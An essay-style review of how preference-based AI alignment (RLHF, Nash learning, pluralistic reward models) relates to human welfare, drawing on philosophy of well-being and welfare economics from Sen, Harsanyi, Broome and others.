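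The loss comes from the curve of the logistic function. If the chance of picking A rose in a straight line with the utility gap, averaging over raters would also average their utilities. For example, if each rater picked A with a probability of 50% plus half her utility gap, A would win 41% of comparisons and B would come first, as it does on average utility. On the logistic curve, the experienced cooks' gap of 0.3 moves their choice rate from 50% to 95%. The beginners' gap is three times as large in the other direction, but it can move their rate only about 5 percentage points further from 50%, so most of the difference in strength disappears.

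Gölz and colleagues construct populations in which this makes the best answer impossible to find. Following their pattern, suppose β is 4.6, so that a user picks an answer worth 0 over one worth 1 only 1% of the time. For 2.3% of users, one special answer is worth 1 and the others are worth 0. Everyone else gets 0 from the special answer and 0.01 from each of the others. Across all users, every comparison then comes out 50-50. The special answer is worth 0.023 on average and each of the others 0.0098, but a developer with one comparison from each user could only guess which one is special. If there are many answers, the guess will usually be wrong, so the distortion is close to 2.34.

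Their general lower bound for one comparison per user is (β/2) · (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β)), which is close to β/2 when β is large. Nash learning matches it exactly. Standard RLHF does worse:

| Worst-case distortion for large β | Without a KL constraint | With a KL constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | between about β and β²/4 | can grow exponentially with β |
| Nash learning | about β/2 | about β/2 |

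DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this model. The results without a KL constraint also apply to public leaderboards that fit one Bradley-Terry model to everyone's votes. When β is 4.6, Nash learning guarantees a distortion of at most 2.34, and RLHF without a KL constraint guarantees at most 5.5. A KL constraint caps the divergence that a KL penalty penalises, and Gölz and colleagues prove that for each policy trained with the penalty, some cap would give the same result.

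RLHF gets worse under a KL constraint because the policy may have to choose between answers that raters rarely compared. In an example with β still at 4.6, 95% of users value answers X, Y and Z at 0.2, 0 and 1, while the other 5% value them at 0, 1 and 0. Z appears in the data fifty times as often as X or Y, so the scores of X and Y depend mostly on how often each beats Z. X does so 4.8% of the time and Y 5.9%, so the reward model scores Y above X. If the starting model hardly ever writes Z, a tight constraint stops the policy from writing it much more often, and the policy moves towards Y, even though Y is worth only 0.05 on average and X is worth 0.19. Nash learning chooses X, which beats Y 68% of the time.

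If raters' comparison pairs are not drawn independently, the distortion of RLHF has no upper limit. But these results are all worst cases and don't show how much a typical population loses. The population in the 2.34 example loses only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, because a ratio can be large when both quantities in it are small. The exponential result also depends on raters comparing a mix of answers very different from what the starting model writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the comparison pairs come from the starting model itself, which seems closer to common practice.

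Average utility is also a contestable benchmark. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the rest. The two have the same average utility, but someone who cares about equality would choose the first. Gölz and colleagues regard high average utility as necessary but not sufficient for successful alignment. Others might deny that it is necessary, for instance if the only way to raise the average is to satisfy a few people's very intense demands at everyone else's expense.

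### Remedies and what they assume

One remedy is to have the reward model output a range of possible utilities for each answer, so that developers can see where raters disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, in which raters judged about half the comparisons by each standard. They did not tell the model which standard applied. In one version of the method, the text of the answers explained 89% of the variation in estimated utility for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined, which showed that the method had detected the conflict between the standards.

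The researchers then tested the models on pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. Another version of the new method did so 32% of the time when the researchers judged each answer by its average estimated score. When they used the bottom 1% of each answer's range instead, the rate fell to 13%. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions was then 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

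The improvement came from a cautious rule, which avoids any answer that might be very bad by some raters' standards. The rule assumes that the low estimates for different answers are on a common scale. It also lets raters with strong objections effectively veto an answer, which is attractive for dangerous requests but much less so for a blunt comment on a poem. The method doesn't recover average utility. For the white sauce, a version that estimates a mean and a variance would still give A the higher mean, because A wins more than half of its comparisons.

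Nash learning counts each comparison as a vote, regardless of how much the rater cares, so it doesn't need a common scale for raters' utilities. But the distortion guarantee depends on such a scale, because average utility is meaningful only if a utility of 1 represents the same benefit for everyone.

Personalisation avoids much of the problem by giving different people different answers. If the experienced cooks get A and the beginners get B, average utility is 0.54, compared with 0.36 when everyone gets B. If an answer affects only the person who reads it, nobody has to decide whether a beginner's gain outweighs an experienced cook's. But personalisation doesn't settle what a chatbot should say when its answer could help one person harm another. Halpern and colleagues also warn that personalisation may narrow the range of information people see and reinforce what they already believe.

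It also requires developers to link several judgements by the same person. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that developers can't identify hidden types of rater from pairwise choices alone, and need rankings of at least three answers. Halpern and colleagues cite results in which two comparisons from each rater are enough, under some assumptions about the structure of utilities. These findings may conflict less than they seem to, because a ranking of three answers also links several comparisons by one person. Systems that personalise from only a few choices make up for the missing data by assuming that people's tastes vary along a small number of shared dimensions.

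Developers could instead estimate each person's utilities and combine them openly. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, give each person a weight and look for the model with the highest weighted sum of utilities. They justify using this sum with a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, and assume that everyone's utility is a linear function of the same features. A developer can also limit how much any person or group may lose. In the white sauce example, B has the higher sum if everyone is weighted equally, and A does only if the experienced cooks have more than 75% of the total weight. The advantage of this method is that the developer has to choose the weights deliberately, whereas pooling ratings into one score weights people without anyone having decided how.

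Wojtowicz and colleagues also consider picking one person at random and following that person's preferences. This rule gives nobody a reason to misreport what they want, and it doesn't require comparing people's utilities. It would select A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, however strongly the beginners felt.

Explicit weights require the most information about how one person's utility compares with another's. Choices can't fully supply it, because a score gap is the utility gap multiplied by sharpness. The beginners' log-odds of 9 in favour of sauce answer B would fit a utility gap of 0.3 and a sharpness of 30 as well as a gap of 0.9 and a sharpness of 10, and collecting more of their judgements wouldn't show which pair is right. With the smaller gap, average utility would favour A by 0.06 (0.6 × 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.3). A threefold difference in sharpness is plausible, given the sixfold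 range in Xing's tilted-bar data. To know which answer is better on average, the developer would need evidence of how much people care that doesn't come from how reliably they choose.

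## Whether satisfying preferences is good for people: the philosophical arguments

Even a perfect measure of how much each user wants each answer would not show whether people are better off for getting the answers they want. That depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* lists three standard kinds of theory. Hedonists think that only pleasure and the absence of pain matter. Objective-list theorists think that some things, such as friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them. Desire theorists hold the preference-satisfaction theory, which says that people are better off when they get what they want.

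*Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood, 2014) describes the simplest form of the theory, on which it is good for you in itself when something you want comes about, and bad for you when it doesn't. Stronger wants count for more. A fulfilled want is good for you even if you don't feel satisfied or never find out that it was fulfilled. In a "summative" version, the value of a whole life depends on the sum of its fulfilled and frustrated wants, while in a "global" version, the best life is the one the person most wants to lead as a whole.

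The theory ties a person's good to what motivates them. The philosopher Peter Railton held that whatever is good for someone must connect with what they would find at least somewhat attractive if they were rational and aware. A season ticket to the opera hardly seems to benefit a woman who would be bored at every performance, however much she learned about opera. The theory also respects people's authority over their own lives. Harsanyi called this preference autonomy, the principle that a person's own wants are the final test of what is good for them.

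The theory also doesn't require a good life to contain any particular things. Heathwood thinks friends and knowledge seem good for everybody because nearly everyone wants them. If someone had no interest at all in knowledge, the view that she would gain nothing from it is at least as plausible as the view that she would benefit anyway. If someone knows what pleasure is like and wants other things more, it seems better for her to get those other things, which is a different problem for hedonists.

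Most desire theorists count only what people want for its own sake. Heathwood gives the example of someone who wants snow in the mountains only because she is going skiing. If she has to cancel the trip, the snow does her no good. People usually want a chatbot's answer for the sake of something else too. The man with tightness in his chest wants an answer because he wants to know whether he is in danger, and he wants to know that because he wants to go on living. So even on the preference-satisfaction theory, getting the answer he prefers is not a benefit in itself. Someone who asks for a joke or a bedtime story is closer to wanting the text for its own sake, so it is more plausible that a preference score measures welfare directly in that case.

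### Wants that seem to do people no good

People often want things because of mistaken beliefs. Heathwood imagines longing for a slice of cherry pie without knowing that he has become severely allergic to cherries. One reply is to count only the wants he would have if he knew the facts. Heathwood prefers to keep the theory unchanged and distinguish what is good in itself from what is good all things considered. Eating the pie seems good for him if we ignore its effects, because it satisfies a strong want. But it also frustrates many later wants, such as to avoid feeling sick and to go on a hike.

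The preference-satisfaction theory counts all the wants in a person's life. The reassuring answer gives the man with the tight chest an evening of the comfort he wants, but an early death then frustrates almost everything else he wants. The theory therefore favours the advice to see a doctor, although he might pick the reassurance if shown both answers. So one can accept the theory and still deny that the answer a person picks in a single comparison is the better one for that person.

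A harder objection concerns people who have stopped wanting what they cannot have. The philosopher Jon Elster named this after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour, and Martha Nussbaum made it central to her work on women in poor countries. Suppose a girl's family keeps her out of school, and by the age of 20 she no longer wants an education. If she gets everything she still wants, the theory seems to imply that nothing is wrong.

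A defender can reply that we should compare her life with the one she could have had. With schooling she would have formed many more wants and fulfilled a good number of them, so on the summative version she has lost something. This reply isn't fully convincing, because an ambitious life also contains more frustration, and her total could be higher or lower. Still, not all adaptation is regrettable. A runner who loses a leg and takes up chess enthusiastically has not deceived himself about what is good for him. Comparisons between answers raise a small version of the same problem, because preference scores have no zero point and the winning answer may still be bad. A patient whose doctors have always brushed her off may be content with a chatbot that does the same.

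Derek Parfit raised the problem of wants about remote matters. He imagines meeting a stranger with a disease believed to be fatal, feeling strong sympathy and wanting the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit knowing. On the simplest theory, the recovery makes Parfit's life go better, which he found implausible. Mark Overvold proposed counting only wants for things that could not happen unless the person existed at the time. But this excludes a fan's want for her team to win, even if she wants it as badly as anything for herself. Heathwood suggests that fulfilling a want benefits a person only if the fulfilment enters her experience. That handles both cases, but it implies that a spouse's affair does you no harm if you never find out and it affects nothing else you care about.

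A paid rater is in much the same position as Parfit. She may sincerely hope that the man with the tight chest sees a doctor, but she will never learn whether he did. Satisfying her preference could benefit only him, and the theory gives no reason to expect that it will unless he shares the preference.

People also knowingly choose what is worse for themselves. Overvold argued that desire theories make self-sacrifice impossible. A sacrifice must be voluntary, informed and against the person's interests. But if a person chooses something freely and with full information, it is what she most wants, so the theory implies that it is best for her. Heathwood replies that this doesn't follow on the summative version. A woman who gives up her career to nurse her father may get the outcome she most prefers, even though keeping her career would have fulfilled her own wants more overall. The reply works,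 but it too relies on separating what a person chooses from what benefits her.

Malicious desires are less of a problem for desire theories of welfare than they first seem. If a man wants to torment his neighbour and enjoys it, a desire theorist can accept that success is good for him and still condemn it morally. That answer is reasonable if we distinguish a person's welfare from what anyone ought to do. It also means that even a perfect measure of users' welfare would be an incomplete objective for a chatbot, since some users want help harming other people.

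Parfit's case of addiction seems the most relevant to products that people use every day. He imagines offering you an injection of a drug that will make you wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, along with an unlimited supply. A theory that adds up fulfilled desires implies that you should accept. Some philosophers reply that only desires you want to have should count, but many people, and all animals, never form desires about their own desires. Parfit's own solution was the global version of the theory, which counts desires about one's life as a whole. *The philosophy of wellbeing* (Happier Lives Institute, 2025) also presents this version as a way to explain why addiction is bad for people. Heathwood objects that some people have no desires about their lives as a whole. He suggests counting only desires for things that hold real appeal for the person, not mere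 dispositions to pursue something.

All of these repairs have problems, but some repair seems necessary. Otherwise, the view implies that a company could benefit its users without limit by making them crave conversation and then supplying it.

### Better-informed preferences

The most popular way to repair the theory is to idealise the preferences. Informed-preference theories hold that what is good for you is what you would want if you knew and vividly appreciated all the facts, other than facts about what is good or bad. Henry Sidgwick formulated a view of this kind, and John Rawls later developed one. Such a view gives the right answer about the pie, and about the man who would ask for the blunt answer if he knew what his symptom can mean.

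James Griffin observed that he might love caviar if he fully appreciated it, but he doesn't, so giving it to him now would not benefit him. Railton's version avoids this difficulty by asking what your fully informed self would want for you as you actually are. Griffin's informed self would know that the actual Griffin dislikes caviar and would not want it for him. But an informed self might also look down on the uninformed one and wish him ill. Requiring the informed self to be benevolent would make the theory circular, because a benevolent person wants what is good for you, which is what the theory was meant to define. Murphy (1999) lists difficulties of this sort as a reason to reconsider whether desire theories need hypothetical wants at all.

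A broader objection is that idealising preferences brings in a standard of good from outside them. The political theorist Robert Goodin used the term "laundering" preferences for filtering out the defective ones before counting the rest. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object that a preference ordering doesn't determine what counts as full information, or which conditions are distorting enough to disqualify a choice. Someone has to settle these questions by judging what authentic or flourishing people are like.

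This charge seems right about some idealisations and too strong about others. Adding a medical fact requires no theory of the good life, and the person's own wants still determine what follows from it. So a theorist can hold, as *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* does, that welfare consists in satisfying informed preferences. The charge has more force where the result depends on how the person reflects. A woman wondering whether to leave her husband might reach one conclusion after a week with her sister and the opposite one after a week with her priest, even if she knew the same facts both times. To say which conclusion reveals her good, we would need a view about which kind of reflection to trust. In the chest-pain case, almost any sensible way of reflecting leads to the same answer, so the problem hardly arises.

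### Preferences as evidence of welfare

Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, think it is plainly false that welfare is preference satisfaction, since people don't always choose in their own interest and sometimes choose badly when they try to. But they think preferences are still useful as evidence of welfare. When people are concerned with their own interests and judge them reasonably well, their preferences are a reliable sign of what is good for them, whatever the correct theory of welfare is.

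Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, sets out the conditions as Hausman later developed them:

1. the person has true beliefs about the available options;
2. she can competently judge what is good for her;
3. her choice aims at her own well-being.

Someone who drinks poisoned water without knowing what arsenic is fails the first condition. A mildly hungry person who gives her sandwich to a starving stranger fails the third, so her choice isn't evidence that going without lunch was good for her. Hausman (2012) concludes in *Why Satisfy Preferences?* that there is little reason to satisfy preferences when they are not good evidence of welfare.

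Paid raters fail the third condition by design, because they judge answers meant for someone else. Their own well-being depends much more on their pay and working conditions than on which answer they pick. So their comparisons are not evidence of welfare in the way Hausman and McPherson describe. A rater's choice could still be evidence of what is good for the user, as a third party's advice can be. The adapted conditions would be that the rater has true beliefs about the two answers, is competent to judge what is good for this user, and honestly aims to serve him.

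A cardiologist rating answers to a man's question about chest pain meets these adapted conditions well. She knows what the symptom can mean, and she doesn't need to know much about him because almost everyone wants to avoid a heart attack. On medical questions she is a better judge of what is good for him than he is, and closer to Railton's informed adviser than any ordinary user could be. Her advantage shrinks if he asks whether to retire early, because the best answer depends on what he cares about, and she sees only his prompt.

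Users who compare answers to their own questions usually aim at their own good, and they know their own circumstances. But people tend to ask questions because they don't know the answer, so they are weak judges where they most need help. They judge better when they can try the answer out first, for instance by cooking a recipe before voting on it.

Hausman needs a way to tell when the conditions hold without relying on a theory of welfare. He appeals to platitudes, such as that illness makes people worse off. Hersch points out that if a platitude settles a case, nobody needs to consult preferences about it. He suggests a more charitable reading of Hausman, in which we use platitudes to identify the kinds of situation where people choose well, and then trust their choices in similar situations that no platitude covers. Developers reason in the same way if they check a reward model on questions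 with known answers and then rely on it for questions without them. The strength of this inference depends on how similar the two sets of questions are, and questions with known answers differ from requests for personal advice in a way that matters here.

Two objections remain. *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2015) argues that someone still has to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough evidence of welfare, or the best we have. Hersch argues that platitudes support other measures equally well, including life satisfaction surveys and health data. If people prefer one policy but report more satisfaction under another, Hausman's account gives no grounds for choosing between the two measures. The same problem would arise if a chatbot's preference scores rose while its users' reported life satisfaction fell, and trusting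 the scores would then require a further argument.

### Judging an answer as a good answer

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, think that AI researchers should stop treating preferences as basic. On the "preferentist" view they oppose, people can be modelled as roughly maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, expected-utility maximisation is the standard of rationality, and AI systems should be aligned with the preferences of one person or the combined preferences of many. The view is widespread, though often unstated. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, annotated 94 highly cited papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most did not define values and used preferences as a stand-in.

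Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue, in part, that a preference contains too little information because it orders two options without recording why. Two raters might both favour the advice to see a doctor, one because it is medically sound and the other because it sounds professional. Their votes are identical, but their reasons would support different judgements of a later answer that sounded professional but was wrong. People construct preferences from reasons and values, so the researchers think a system needs to learn those to make guesses about new cases that people would endorse.

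They also argue that some values have no common scale. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy at serious risk of poverty and moving to a prosperous country with no political freedom. She may find neither option better without finding them equally good. The difference shows when one option improves slightly. Suppose a rater can't rank answer A, which argues for staying, against answer B, which argues for leaving, so she picks each half the time. A⁺ is answer A with a small factual error corrected, and she picks it over A 90% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model then gives A and B equal scores, puts A⁺ ahead of both by 2.2, and predicts that A⁺ will beat B 90% of the time. But correcting an error doesn't help her decide whether freedom matters more than security, so she might still pick A⁺ over B only about half the time, and no set of scores would then fit all three rates.

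Another difficulty is that preferences change. If they change because a person learns something, a system can aim at what she would want once she knew it. But preferences can also change through drift, an act of will, or an oppressive or addictive environment, and then there may be no better-informed preferences to aim at. A system that aims at what she currently wants may change her wants in undesirable ways. Expected utility theory doesn't help, because it covers how to pursue preferences and doesn't determine which ones are acceptable.

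Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single reward score can work for narrow tasks such as planning a trip or checking homework, where they think people are usually willing to trade their values off on one scale. They mainly dispute what the score means. They argue that raters comparing answers are usually judging "goodness-of-a-kind", such as how well a response follows an instruction. On this view, RLHF already trains models to meet a standard for good answers, and describing it as satisfying users' preferences is inaccurate. This account fits how paid raters work better than the preference-satisfaction reading does, and it explains why comparisons can be useful even when the rater has no personal stake in the answer.

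They propose judging a general-purpose chatbot by the standard of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants. It helps her make hard choices without claiming to know which option is best, puts her deeper values ahead of a passing request, and refuses to harm others on her behalf. It would presumably tell the man with the tight chest to see a doctor, even if he had hoped to hear something else.

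If an assistant is good because it leaves people better off, developers need a view of welfare to choose its standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead want the people whom a system affects to negotiate its standards. For example, they imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted stories. Most would say yes, and adding up their answers might track their immediate welfare, but it would ignore the claims of copyright owners. A negotiated rule could give those owners a veto.

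People may not agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that agreeing on norms is easier than agreeing on a single ranking of all outcomes, and that people can use separate systems when a system's effects on others are small. They also suggest relying on norms that people would accept if they negotiated. This suggestion has the same weakness as idealised preferences, because somebody has to decide how the imaginary negotiation would go.

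### Recording the reasons behind a choice

Edelman and colleagues want to represent values in a richer form, which they call "thick models of value". Philosophers call a concept thick if it both describes and evaluates, as "kind" does, and thin if it only evaluates, as "better" does. A thick model includes some account of what can count as a value and how values relate to one another, so that it can distinguish values from addictions, fads and social pressure.

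The best-developed example is moral graph elicitation, in which a language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as a Christian girl asking ChatGPT for advice because she is considering an abortion. The interviewer asks what they would pay attention to when choosing how to respond, such as whether the response is supportive. The method treats these criteria as the person's values unless they are merely means to something else. The interviewer doesn't ask which recommendation people prefer, because their answers would mostly reproduce a familiar political split.

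Raters' reasons could give a developer information that their comparisons alone cannot. Suppose a rater picks a reassuring answer about chest pain and explains that she was looking for kindness. Her choice then supports kind answers in general but is no evidence that this one is medically sound. The developer can look for an answer that is both kind and medically sound.

Edelman and colleagues also criticise writing values down as plain text, as companies do in the constitutions that guide their models. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, the instruction to "be helpful" could support giving them, refusing, or explaining the ideas without giving the answers. They want the model to have enough structure to settle such cases consistently.

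They compare that structure to a grammar, which limits how people can express themselves but not what they express. The comparison is only partly convincing. Their framework would exclude acquiring wealth from a person's values if it is only a means to an end, but a self-made millionaire might insist that building a fortune is part of what makes his life worthwhile, and deciding whether to believe him requires a judgement about content. They do at least make such decisions openly, whereas a preference dataset mixes ambition, habit and pressure without anyone having to decide which of them reflect a person's values. They concede that the approach is still mostly theoretical and has few implementations.

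### Optimising for well-being

In *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that every provider should offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode trained and evaluated for long-term well-being. They accept immediate preference as a reasonable objective for coding or summarising, but they worry about advice on relationships, habits and difficult decisions, where the answer that pleases a user now may serve her badly later.

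They give the example of a user who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest's ambiguous messages. "They're probably just busy" is a fine answer once, but repeated for weeks it can keep her from facing what is going on, and comparing single answers would never penalise this pattern. A well-being mode might let her choose between a concierge that does as she asks, a collaborator that thinks with her and a coach that challenges her. When the coach disagreed, it would briefly explain why, citing her own goals or the evidence, and she could overrule it.

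Training such a mode requires some signal of how conversations turned out for users. The cheapest option that Anderson and colleagues describe is to score each answer for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping the user to tolerate uncertainty. Researchers would first have to check that those features predict outcomes. Developers could also train a model to predict a conversation's eventual effect on the user from part of it. The most expensive option is to follow users over time and compare whole conversations by whether they led to less regret or greater clarity.

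Regret is a kind of preference, held by the same user at a later date. It has advantages as evidence, because she has seen some of the consequences and is judging her own life, but the older objections still apply. A chatbot trained to minimise regret could succeed by giving better advice, or by persuading people that things could not have gone otherwise, which is the problem of the fox and the grapes again. People who come to serious harm may also be unable to answer a follow-up survey.

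Critics may also doubt that anyone can measure long-term well-being accurately enough to train on it, or without intrusive surveillance. Anderson and colleagues agree that follow-ups are hard and must protect privacy. They point to established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, and argue that existing metrics such as engagement and retention also affect people's long-term outcomes, yet nobody audits them. This is a good reason to collect long-term measures for evaluation, but a weaker reason to optimise them, since questionnaire scores can be overoptimised too.

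Anderson and colleagues answer the charge of paternalism by saying that users choose the mode and can leave it. A person who asks to be challenged is acting on a preference about how her life should go, like someone who asks a friend to keep him to a diet, and taking her at her word is hard to call disrespectful. This answer is less helpful for people who would benefit from the mode but never select it. Making it the default would reach them, but would weaken the claim that they had chosen it. Anderson and colleagues also acknowledge that labels and defaults steer people even in an opt-in design.

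Even when users opt in, the provider would decide what counts as an improvement in that mode, and it also earns money from continued use. Anderson and colleagues want companies to disclose what each mode optimises, report how it affects different groups of users, and repeat the same tests after major updates. Disclosure would let outsiders object to a company's idea of a good life, but the company would still choose it.

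## How welfare economics separates choice from welfare

A company that doesn't want to impose its own idea of a good life could defer to what people choose. For much of the twentieth century, economists evaluating taxes, prices and public projects similarly treated people's choices as the measure of what was good for them, so they didn't have to say what makes a life go well. Critics within economics then worked out what we can and can't infer about welfare from people's choices. Their arguments apply to a rater's choice between two answers as much as to a shopper's choice between two goods.

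### Utility as a summary of choices

In the 1870s, economists such as William Stanley Jevons used "utility" as a measure of happiness. Nobody knew how to measure happiness, and later economists found that they could explain what people buy without it. In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed starting from choices alone. If a shopper takes tea when she could have had coffee, she reveals a preference for tea. To be consistent, she must then never take coffee when tea is available. If her choices from every pair and triple of drinks are consistent in this way, an economist can give each drink a number such that she always takes the available drink with the highest number. In this theory, known as revealed preference, those numbers are her utilities.

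In older models, people choose things because they prefer them. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that in revealed preference theory, choice comes first and a preference ordering only represents it formally. A Bradley-Terry reward model summarises choices in much the same way, but allows for some randomness. Neither procedure connects a higher number with pleasure or benefit.

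Economists nevertheless used these numbers to judge whether people were better off. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected that this assumes too little, because we can also learn what people want in other ways, such as by asking them, and too much, because a choice may be a compromise between several considerations, of which the chooser's own welfare may be only one. He first made this argument in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973). He wrote in *Rational Fools* (1977) that an egoist, an altruist and a class-conscious militant all appear to maximise their own utility if they choose consistently, which he called "definitional egoism".

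Sen distinguished two ways in which concern for others can affect a choice. If the thought of someone being tortured makes you ill and you try to stop it, you act from sympathy, and you will feel better if you succeed. If the thought doesn't make you feel worse off, but you try to stop the torture because you think it is wrong, you act from commitment, and you may knowingly choose what is worse for you. A rater who marks down a funny answer because the guidelines forbid jokes is in a similar position, since she is following a rule she agreed to apply. People also choose by mistake or out of habit, as when a man orders his usual dish without reading the menu.

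A single ranking of options can't represent all of this. *Rational Fools* proposes adding "metarankings", which are rankings of a person's possible preference rankings. A smoker who lights a cigarette every evening may wish she wanted cigarettes less, but her choices reveal only the preferences she already has.

Sen argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that we can't tell whether someone's choices are consistent without referring to something outside those choices, such as her aims or values. Suppose a guest takes an apple when there are two in a bowl, but declines the same apple when it is the only one left. She has chosen the apple over taking nothing in the first case and taking nothing over the apple in the second, which breaks Samuelson's requirement. But her choices make sense if she is trying not to take the last apple.

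### Harsanyi's theorem and the two senses of "utility"

The most influential attempt to connect preferences with total welfare is the theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. It has three conditions:

1. each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms;
2. the overall ranking of lotteries, from society's point of view, also satisfies them;
3. if nobody prefers lottery M to lottery L and at least one person prefers L, then L ranks above M overall.

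If these conditions hold, the overall ranking follows a weighted sum of individual utilities:

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

Here each u is a person's von Neumann-Morgenstern utility and each weight a is positive. The third condition implies that overall value depends only on each person's expected utility. A half-and-half mixture of two lotteries gives each person the average of their expected utilities from the two, and by the second condition its overall value must be the average of the two lotteries' overall values. The formula must therefore be a weighted sum, apart from an added constant, because no other function of people's expected utilities meets this requirement for every pair of lotteries.

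*Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* points out that Harsanyi's theorem shows only that moral evaluation must follow totals of utility numbers, which leaves open what those numbers mean. Harsanyi believed that the theorem justified utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total welfare. Sen objected in the 1970s that a function can represent someone's preferences perfectly without measuring that person's welfare, and the economist John Weymark later stated this objection formally.

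For example, suppose welfare is measurable and each of two people has a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility equal to the square root of their welfare. Each would choose a certain welfare level of 36 over an even chance of 100 or 0, because the certain level has a utility of 6 and the gamble has an expected utility of 5. One policy gives the two people welfare levels of 100 and 0, and another gives them 36 each.

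| Policy | Total welfare | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| (100, 0) | 100 | 10 + 0 = 10 |
| (36, 36) | 72 | 6 + 6 = 12 |

The first policy produces more welfare, but the second has the higher sum of utilities. Many people would think the second policy better. If they accept these welfare figures, their reason for thinking so must be that they care about how welfare is distributed, or that they think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off.

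In *Lessons from economics*, Broome blames much of the confusion on the word "utility", which economists use in two senses. In discussions of policy it often means a person's good, while in the theory of choice it means the value of a function that represents preferences. In the second sense, people whose preferences satisfy the axioms always maximise their expected utility, so they are neutral about risks to it. Economists who equated the two senses concluded that people must also be neutral about risks to their own good. This doesn't follow, and the couple in the example are averse to such risks.

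Broome quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow, who noted in 1951 that we could replace the von Neumann-Morgenstern scale with its square, say that people maximise the expected square root of utility, and still describe exactly the same behaviour. He thought that if we gave the original scale ethical significance, people's taste for gambling would determine how society should distribute income.

Broome also offers a better defence of Harsanyi than Harsanyi gave. When we call one quantity of welfare larger than another, we may mean that it counts for more when we weigh the two. In the example, someone with a certain 36 is offered a gamble in which she could gain 64 or lose 36, with equal probability. She declines, so the possible loss counts for more with her than the possible gain. If that is what "larger" means, the loss is larger, and the original welfare figures were wrong. The utility figures,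 a gain of 4 and a loss of 6, would be right.

As Broome admits, this argument is weak on its own, since she may decline the gamble because risk to her welfare is bad in itself. He thinks Harsanyi's theorem strengthens it. If the theorem's conditions hold, the same numbers determine how gains and losses count within one life and how they count between people, so it is more natural to treat those numbers as amounts of welfare. Anyone who still denies that they are has to explain what else an amount of welfare could be. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) concedes that Broome and Mathias Risse, in a related proposal, identify a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he doesn't think their proposal justifies Harsanyi's interpretation.

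In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves thinks that the dispute is about what "well-being" means. She compares it to asking whether one cube is twice as big as another. A cube with sides twice as long has four times the surface area and eight times the volume, and ordinary talk about size doesn't determine whether "twice as big" refers to length, area or volume. In her view, people before decision theory agreed that some lives were better than others, and that a hundred dollars does more for a poor person than a rich one, but their use of "well-being" didn't fix an exact scale. Harsanyi was therefore free to choose one, much as physicists chose a precise meaning for "mass" after relativity.

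Greaves's argument has some force because the rival scales are hard to defend. We could instead measure happiness by counting the distinguishable steps between one level and another, or by using some quantity in the brain that turns out to underlie it. But there might be many more small steps between two very happy states than between two miserable ones, even if the first difference matters no more to anyone. The von Neumann-Morgenstern scale at least reflects how much a difference matters when something is at stake. Greaves calls her conclusion about the word's meaning tentative.

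This defence doesn't help someone who wants to infer welfare from choices. Greaves starts from a ranking of lotteries by how good they are for each person, and uses the axioms to turn that ranking into amounts. Only someone who accepts the preference-satisfaction theory can replace the ranking with the person's preferences, and even then the person's choices may not match them. Greaves also accepts the separate criticism that each person's scale has its own arbitrary unit. If we double the first person's utilities in the example, the totals become 20 and 18, and the unequal policy has the higher total.

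The "average utility" that Gölz and colleagues use to measure distortion requires the same care. A chatbot with high average utility in their sense satisfies strong preferences, but it produces high average welfare only if people prefer what is good for them.

### Ranking only what people choose without conflict

One response to these difficulties is to define welfare directly in terms of choice, without claiming that choices reveal anything deeper, as Bernheim and Rangel (2008) do in *Beyond Revealed Preference*. On this view, an economist respects choices because they are the person's own, whatever produced them. Bernheim thinks that inferring well-being from choices and measuring it directly both raise serious conceptual difficulties.

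They need a rule for people whose choices conflict. They describe each situation by a set of options X and an "ancillary condition" d, which is a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but that an outside planner would treat as irrelevant. Examples are the order of the options, the wording of the question and the time at which the person decides. If C(X, d) is the set of options that the person is willing to choose in that situation, their rule is:

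x P* y if and only if y is never in C(X, d) when x is in X

In words, x is better for someone than y if she never chooses y when x is available.

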